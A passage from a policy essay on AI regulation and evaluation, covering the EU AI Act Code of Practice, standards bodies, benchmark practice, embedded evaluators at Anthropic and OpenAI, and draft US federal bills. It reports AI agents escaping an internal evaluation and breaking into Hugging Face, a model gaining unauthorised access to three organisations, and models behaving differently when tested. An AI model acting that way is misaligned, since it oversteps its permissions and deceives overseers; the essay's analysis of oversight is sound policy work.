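| Outside evaluation | "Sufficient" independent testing before release | Outside risk assessment before release, unless the model is safe enough | Outside tests, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found |
| Systemic risks | Six, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research | Four compulsory, with discrimination optional | The same four compulsory, plus a duty to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights |
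| Data obtained from other companies | Check for copyright problems before signing a contract | Make reasonable efforts to learn whether web data was collected lawfully | No specific duty |

The four compulsory risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Companies' public complaints offer one way to test where these changes came from. In February 2025 Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, criticised the draft Code, including its provisions on copyright and outside testing. The copyright duty in the table was weaker in the next draft and gone by July, as would be expected if the chairs had accepted Google's criticism. But they may instead have decided that the duty went beyond their mandate, since the Act requires a developer to have a policy for complying with copyright law but doesn't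 mention checking other companies' datasets. The final Code still tells developers not to crawl known piracy websites and to respect machine-readable refusals by copyright owners.

Google's objection to outside testing was much less successful. The requirement survived, and the final version is more specific than the first. But the exceptions favour developers. A company that starts looking too late or offers unattractive terms might find no qualified evaluator, although the Code calls for an early search and suggests a public call lasting 20 working days.

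The code's treatment of discrimination is the weakest evidence of company influence. Civil society groups protested when the third draft made addressing discrimination optional. But the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much less advanced models can discriminate too. Gardhouse and colleagues cite studies of older language models that associated Muslims with violence and of automated CV screening that disadvantaged applicants by race and sex. They criticise the Act's definition for excluding such harms, which suggests that legislators caused at least part of the problem. The July text also moved closer to the critics' position by instructing developers to consider fundamental rights.

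The companies probably helped to weaken the copyright chapter, though they did not get everything they wanted. A firmer conclusion isn't possible because no public record matches each company's requests with the changes that followed. The Code would be easier to defend if the AI Office had published what the companies asked for in the separate workshops.

### What the Code leaves to developers

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and requires a safety framework much like the ones Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already written for themselves. Developers still make many of the important choices. Gardhouse and colleagues note that developers select the measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and then justify them. For AI agents, for example, the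 Code lists possible safeguards, such as methods of identifying an agent and tools for monitoring incidents, but requires none of them.

This gives developers about as much freedom as California's SB 53 does, but a weak framework protects them less because they must also meet the Act's separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can therefore conclude that the framework itself is inadequate. The maximum fine is also larger. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

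The Commission has also begun to explain how it thinks developers should read the Code. The Code's eighth commitment tells developers to decide who is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this wording in light of the Act's purpose and practice in other dangerous industries, and adds a checklist. The document is public, so competitors and critics can read it too. By contrast, when OpenAI faced a complaint about an ambiguous sentence in its own framework, it simply announced what it had meant.

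### Who signed

Twenty-four model developers had signed the Code by 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also lists Amazon and the French company Mistral as signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

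Meta's objection was not unusual among developers. Google had similar worries about copyright, trade secrets and slower approvals, but signed the Code anyway. Meta may have decided that explaining its own methods to the Commission would be less burdensome than accepting the Code's. Its refusal shows that the Code is optional, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta.

In practice, the Code also influences developers that haven't signed it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". His firm represents model developers in dealings with the EU, so he has seen the Office's approach first-hand. If officials assess companies this way, the Code is becoming the benchmark for all developers.

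### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. During that year it held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and these are still its first choice.

On 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes some of the resources for using these powers, including a panel of 60 independent scientists, a lead scientific adviser, and confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model.

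The EU gained its new AI Act enforcement powers just after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the first intrusion with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Many of the questions were about copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevented the theft of their models, how much access they gave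 outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the spokesman also mentioned withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases, a possibility the Commission had not previously raised in public about particular incidents.

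By October it was clear that some requests concerned the July escape of OpenAI's agents, whose victim was the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article. In November the Commission followed up with both companies, asking how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

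The Act may not clearly cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes during testing. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, and a model still in testing may not have reached any market. The Commission's best answer is probably that a developer already selling models in the EU has to manage their risks throughout development.

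In four months the AI Office appears to have imposed no fines and ordered no changes to a model. Four months is a short time compared with the European cases against Apple, which took years, and asking questions is a sensible first step. But a company's own answers can't establish whether it is safe. Three civil society groups made this point in an open letter in November, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

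### How the standards committee works

Unlike the Code of Practice, harmonised standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations from across Europe. They set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission formally asked them to write standards for the AI Act on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

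A standard reaches legal effect in several steps:

1. Experts in one of the committee's five working groups write a draft. They come mostly through national standards organisations, and their employers usually pay for their time.
2. The national organisations circulate the draft for public comment, and the working group revises it.
3. The national organisations vote, with larger countries carrying more weight.
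4. The Commission checks whether the standard fulfils its request and the Act.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity.

Companies therefore influence the text mainly in the first two steps, and don't vote directly the way Allied's recruits did on plastic conduit. More than 1,000 experts have contributed, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes most participation to large multinationals, which can afford teams of experienced experts, while small firms, academics and civil society groups struggle to keep up.

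The committee can also adopt texts from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, whose joint AI committee has been working since 2018. This saves time and spares companies from following two sets of rules. But ISO and IEC guidelines exclude legal compliance from their standards, so a text written for a worldwide market may not address the rights that the AI Act is supposed to protect. The European committee wrote EN 18286 specifically for the Act.

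### Counting the experts

The best-known count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies, and 9% for civil society. It compiled its list from public information because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of participants.

Those 143 people are a small part of the 1,000 or more who have contributed, and they may be unrepresentative, because consultants have a reason to advertise committee work. The count also does not measure how much each person writes. It classes consultants as industry representatives, which is reasonable if their clients sell AI but less so if they advise public bodies. Still, the figure is consistent with *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space*, and Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that the members come largely from industry. Outsiders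 cannot produce a better count while the names remain secret.

Corporate Europe Observatory raised this problem with the European Commission. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that transparency is a key principle for standards bodies and that the committee reminds participants of a code of conduct at every meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the complaint also accused the Commission of failing to ensure a balance of interests.

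Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, examined the Commission's documents and sought a meeting with its officials. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to secure more openness from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't compel the Commission to comply, but it often follows her advice.

An engineer may speak more frankly about a product's weaknesses if competitors and journalists won't read the comments. That might justify leaving individual remarks out of the minutes, but not hiding who attended or who employs them. The IETF wrote QUIC on public mailing lists, and the companies still took part.

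Money is an equally serious obstacle. The EU helps to pay for trade unions, consumer groups and environmental organisations to follow standards work, but they can't vote, and one or two specialists have to cover several projects, while a large company can send a different employee to each. The finished standards also usually cost money. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to release four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The ruling threatens income from sales of standards in the same way as the US decision on ASTM's standards.

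### Missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC were originally due to send the Commission their final report by 30 April 2025, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), but they missed the deadline. The draft of EN 18286 reached public consultation only in October 2025, and the expected date for the set of standards moved to the end of 2026.

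The committee had no settled method for deciding whether a recruitment system respects fundamental rights, and it began work before legislators had finished the Act. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports two decisions that CEN and CENELEC's Technical Board made that autumn to help the committee deliver. CEN and CENELEC also allowed small drafting groups to finish the most delayed texts, and let a standard skip the final vote if it had passed the previous one. These changes saved months but left less time for groups that already had trouble keeping up.

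Companies faced duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 without standards explaining how to meet them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on important parts of the Act. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, and legislators adopted it in July 2026.

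| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

This change is easier to connect with a company request than any of the changes to the Code. The companies got a delay of 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second, but no pause for general-purpose models, and there was an independent reason for the delay. A small firm that had to interpret the Act by itself would have spent more on lawyers, relative to its size, than a large one. But the delay leaves people such as job applicants without the Act's protection while companies, including those that supply many of the committee's experts, keep selling existing products. There is no evidence that those experts deliberately slowed the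 work.

### The Commission's means of control

The Commission can influence a harmonised standard at three points. It writes the request, which sets the subjects and the deadline. It can replace that request to match changes in the law, as it did after the Act was adopted. It also assesses each finished standard and can refuse to cite it, or cite only part of it. In October 2026 it cited EN 18286 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). It has not yet cited other standards in the programme.

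The Commission's third power is to write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, ignore the request's terms or fail to protect fundamental rights. A company that follows them gets the same presumption as it would from following a harmonised standard, while one that doesn't has to show that its own solution is at least as good. The Commission appears never to have used this power under the AI Act, even though the missed deadline gave it grounds to consider doing so.

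The Commission had practical reasons not to write its own specification. It would have needed the same scarce experts as the standards committee, and a rushed specification could have conflicted with standards that were nearly finished. Standards bodies also argue that companies are more likely to follow rules their own engineers have tested. But the Commission's power to step in puts little pressure on a late committee if its members expect the Commission to postpone the law instead.

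The content of the standards may matter more than their timing. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know how accurate its AI agent must be. The planned standard explains how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum accuracy for sale. The omission is defensible, because a single figure would make little sense for products as different as those used for exam marking and border control. But it lets a company follow the standard, choose its own minimum and still be presumed to comply with the law.

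## Who writes and runs the tests of AI models

The US state laws and the EU's Code of Practice depend on tests of what AI models can do, but let developers choose most of the tests. Hydrolevel could read the boiler code that M&M used against it, but an AI test is often not based on a written standard. The company that built the model may also write the questions, run the test and decide what to publish. Industry groups have begun to draft common specifications, and since October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

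### What an evaluation standard has to settle

Until recently, outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants deeper access, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But OpenAI's agents did escape during an internal evaluation, which supports the conclusion.

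The testers also choose which tools the model can use. A model that can run commands, read the error messages and search the web will usually do better than one that can only write text. The testers must also decide how much effort to put into bringing out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may fail every task despite having the skill, and a thief could remove the refusals with some further training. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

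Scoring a test is easy if a program can check whether the model retrieved a secret file, but much harder if experts have to judge whether the model's advice would help a novice make a virus. The developer should set the pass mark and decide who will receive the results before it sees the score.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. The list is sensible, but it omits the threshold a system must meet to pass.

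Giving a model tools and repeated attempts can greatly raise its test score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each task in a hacking test without tools and a 30% chance with them. If testers allow five independent attempts with tools and count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, compared with 10% for a single attempt without tools.

| | One attempt | Five attempts |
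|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 10% | 41% |
| With tools | 30% | 83% |

If the developer considers a score above 50% dangerous, the model scores below that threshold on three of these tests and above it on one. Real gains from extra attempts are usually smaller, because a model that fails a task once often fails again for the same reason. Still, a hacker can keep trying, so 83% is the most relevant figure for this danger. For a customer who needs the model to succeed five times in a row, the relevant figure is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

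Published scores vary in the same way. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of one set of programming problems, depending on the software used to run it. In February 2025 Anthropic raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another set from 63.7% to 70.3% by having the model make several attempts and selecting the most promising.

Companies want their models to score high on useful skills, because that helps sell them, and low on dangerous ones, because that lets the companies release them sooner. Without a standard, a company can test coding ability thoroughly and hacking ability half-heartedly.

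### SWE-bench Verified

Claude's score came from SWE-bench Verified, a test that OpenAI prepared and most of its competitors adopted. The original SWE-bench, which a team led by Princeton researchers released in 2023, contains 2,294 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, then writes a fix. The project's own software tests check whether the fix works.

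In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, with three reviewers for each problem. They flagged 61% for tests that might reject a correct fix and 38% for unclear descriptions. OpenAI worked with the original researchers to select 500 problems that passed the review, and published them that August. Its model GPT-4o scored 33% on the new set and 16% on the old one. OpenAI also needed a reliable version because it used SWE-bench to help judge how autonomous its models were under its Preparedness Framework.

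Anthropic, Google and others soon quoted their SWE-bench Verified scores in product announcements, though nobody required them to use the test. It was free, a computer could mark it, and it cost less to run than the full set. Companies ran it in different ways. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it left out 23 problems that did not work on its systems and reported a score of 54.6%. It disclosed that counting them as failures would have lowered the score to 52.1%.

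By the end of 2025 the best models scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to stop too. The problems and their solutions had been public for years, and some models had been trained on them and could reproduce the original fixes. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In many cases the tests rejected correct fixes. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, so with the best scores already near 80%, the test had little room left to distinguish between the leading models.

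OpenAI's best score was slightly below Anthropic's at the time, which gave it a commercial reason to drop the test. But the problems were public, so anyone could check the faults OpenAI described. More worryingly, OpenAI's reviewers had looked for the same kinds of fault in 2024 and missed many of them. For eighteen months, companies advertised differences of a point or two on a test in which at least 16% of the problems were unsound. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which comes from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had bought a 49% stake.

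### Appia and the Frontier Model Forum

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June to write criteria for checking AI systems against existing standards and laws. For example, an ISO standard might require a company to manage the risks of its AI system without specifying what evidence an assessor should look for. Appia plans to fill such gaps with two layers of specifications, one on what the standards require and one on how to assess compliance.

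Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among its thirteen initial members. The others are the chip designer Arm, six large companies that use AI in their products and services (Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens), two firms that help assess AI systems (Nemko and Naaia), and the AI insurer Armilla AI. Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were not on the list.

Members of the Appia Foundation write its specifications in working groups open to all members. According to the foundation, general members help shape all of its work, while contributors take part in particular projects. There is also a steering tier, and a steering committee will decide whether Appia develops its own certification schemes. Appia planned an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society but had not yet formed it. Its FAQ doesn't mention fees or voting rules, which can matter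 a great deal, as the vote on plastic conduit showed.

Appia promises to make its specifications free, but some will refer to standards that ISO and other bodies sell. In June it was still drafting the specifications, and it told potential members that "early participation is the chance to influence the criteria". It appears not to have published any since.

*Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* argues that a large vendor acting alone would probably have written a framework that served its own interests, and that a neutral host stops any one company from controlling the outcome. This argument is persuasive for a single company, but less so when Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all want the same thing. Siemens and Mastercard, however, buy AI models and so have reason to insist on strict checks. Job applicants and borrowers, whom the finished systems will be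 used to judge, have no comparable representation.

Appia's most important idea is to reuse evidence along the supply chain. Suppose OpenAI shows that a model meets the criteria for resisting manipulation, and a small software firm builds a recruitment product on it. The firm would rely on OpenAI's evidence and test only what it had added, and an employer that bought the product could rely on both sets of results. This could save small firms a lot of money. But if OpenAI tested the model without tools and the firm lets the model read and send emails, OpenAI's result may no longer apply. The specifications will have to define when evidence stops being valid.

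Reuse could also favour large model developers. Customers of a new developer without Appia evidence would have to do all the testing themselves, so many would choose an established supplier. This would raise rivals' costs even if every requirement were reasonable, unless small developers could afford the same assessment.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum has published technical reports on capability tests, danger thresholds and outside assessment, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The reports are not binding, but they give legislators a ready-made description of good practice, written entirely by the companies that would have to follow it.

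### OpenAI's call for monitoring standards

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked for another set of industry standards. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the most urgent need was to monitor models for behaviour that violates their developers' intentions. OpenAI would begin with a voluntary effort meant to complement federal law. For its new model, Astra, the company had already begun monitoring complete records of the model's work, including its reasoning, and requiring an alignment test before wider internal use.

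The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out that a well-resourced developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. Lehane answers that the federal rules should cover only the handful of companies developing the most capable models. He also wants developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models break into, a duty that would have applied to OpenAI in July.

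The content of a monitoring standard will matter more than who proposed it. A company can easily count how many of its models' actions it monitors, but it needs deliberate tests to find out how many bad actions its monitors miss. If a standard measured only coverage, a company could do well on it even if its monitors missed most bad actions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have traditionally had little bargaining power. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluation. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, evaluators still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest,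 evaluators could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for assessments.

After the Hugging Face break-in, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports.

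OpenAI followed on 16 November, introducing four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks for its assessment.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
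| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | It needs confirmation of what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

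Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest payment terms. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which provides only computing power, equipment and workspace. METR relies on donations and has a general policy of not taking payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. The payment terms for Apollo and Goodfire are unclear.

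Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a different kind of commercial interest, because the two companies set up a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. Goodfire also has an unusual relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

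OpenAI sets the outer limits of the testing by METR and Transluce. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the training run. Transluce can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Anthropic and OpenAI can both remove confidential information from evaluators' reports, and OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

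Apollo faces a stricter rule on interviews. It can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee revealed that managers had ignored a warning and Apollo could not establish this independently, it would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish it. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused, which would hint at a problem without telling readers what the employee said.

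Transluce is also barred from publishing results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit, since Apollo argues for embedded evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that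 assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but credits it for choosing credible partners without being forced to.

The evaluators also depend on the developers to invite them back. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Evaluators sometimes criticize developers anyway, as METR did when it publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of how much AI was accelerating the company's research. But the public shouldn't have to rely on evaluators being willing to risk their access. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, which would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying for audits.

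Evaluators have begun to write the terms for their work. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators stand to gain from wide access and long engagements, but a standard they write could correct some of the imbalance in contracts that developers currently draft.

### Government testers

The US government's main testing body for advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The UK has the AI Security Institute. Both have tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI says their work on capabilities and biological misuse led to "concrete improvements" to its systems, and UC Today's *The New Standard* describes similar partnerships with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

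Government testers don't need a developer's money and can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. They still need the developer's cooperation if they have no legal power to demand access to its models. They can also have their own interests. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison in which American models beat the Chinese company DeepSeek's on performance, cost and security. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad, though the findings may well be correct.

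The UK institute made part of its work easy to check in 2024 by releasing Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Outsiders can use it to repeat a test with the same tools and number of attempts. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

US federal review may be much less open. The Next Web reports that the government's rules for reviewing frontier models are secret and that only incumbent companies have read them. It mentions this only in passing, so the claim needs better evidence. If it is true, the leading developers can prepare for the review while a new competitor can't find out what it involves. Even if the test questions have to stay secret, every company that may face the review should be able to read the procedure and the deadlines.

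### California's bills on evaluators

Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. California's legislature passed two bills in 2026 on who is qualified to do such work. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence, transparency and accountability. Anthropic's draft federal bill would not require evaluators to have a licence.

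An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Developers would then have had a strong reason to look for the least demanding assessor, so the state's checks on assessors would have been very important.

OpenAI endorsed both bills in September, along with one on children's use of chatbots and one on screening orders for synthetic genes. Lehane wrote that the company had not supported some of the four bills until the recent jump in AI capabilities.

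It is unclear whether SB 813 and AB 1405 became law. The Next Web reported that Governor Newsom had signed two of the four bills on the Tuesday before OpenAI's announcement, but did not name them. Lehane wrote the next day that all four were still on their way to the governor.

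## The federal rules that Anthropic and OpenAI drafted

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to shape a federal law that would replace some of the state rules they now follow. Anthropic wrote a bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates thought it much weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July. Within four days Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft. OpenAI published a policy blueprint in June and asked Congress for mandatory rules in September. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals.

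### How a policy paper became a bill

Anthropic had published its main ideas in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that AI was advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough. The company wanted governments to be able to stop a release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. President Trump was urging Congress to override state AI laws, as Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* notes. Anthropic opposed this preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework.

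*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino says federal policymakers wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, so the company wrote one and shared it with a few congressional offices.

A company that writes a bill for Congress would almost certainly have the lobbying immunity that Allied Tube failed to obtain. But Anthropic's competitors and critics had to wait for a leak to read its draft, whereas Google's competitors could read and criticise every draft of QUIC at the IETF.

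### What the government could block

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

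The thresholds match those in California's SB 53, where they mainly determine which risks a developer has to write about. If a threshold for disclosure is too high, the public misses some information, but the same mistake in a threshold for blocking models leaves a dangerous model on sale. Cimino defended the numbers as existing law but conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

The scope of the power also depends heavily on the word "imminent". The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be close, but the disaster itself can be further off. A model that can help someone make a deadly virus presents a risk as soon as it is on sale, even if an attacker would need a year to use it. A judge could read Anthropic's draft the same way, or could require signs that somebody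 was planning an attack. The second reading would make the power nearly useless against biological weapons, because the government may not know about such plans.

### One model under Anthropic's draft

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on sale can guide a biology graduate through making a virus that could kill thousands of people.

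1. The evaluator has 72 hours after completing its assessment to report the risk to the Commerce Department.
2. If the department wants to stop the model, it petitions a federal court. It has to make its own detailed case and can't simply rely on the evaluator's finding.
3. The developer can dispute the case, perhaps by arguing that its safeguards stop most attempts or that nobody is known to be planning an attack.
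4. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and has to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.
5. If the judge is persuaded, the court blocks the model. If not, the model stays on sale, and no other federal agency or official may suspend it.

The model also stays on sale until the judge grants an order. Cimino says Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers.

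### The same model under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three more sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Under this bill, an evaluator would have the same 72 hours to refer the virus finding to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model immediately on a preliminary determination, without warning the developer if the danger left no time. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended after that, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. A developer that ignored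 an order could owe $10 million a day.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, models evading control | The same, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes a model commits without human oversight |
| Evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a licence, which they can lose |
| Who stops a model | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce |
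| Burden of proof | The department must persuade a judge who owes it no deference | The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at an internal hearing, and a court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful |
| State law | Overrides rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
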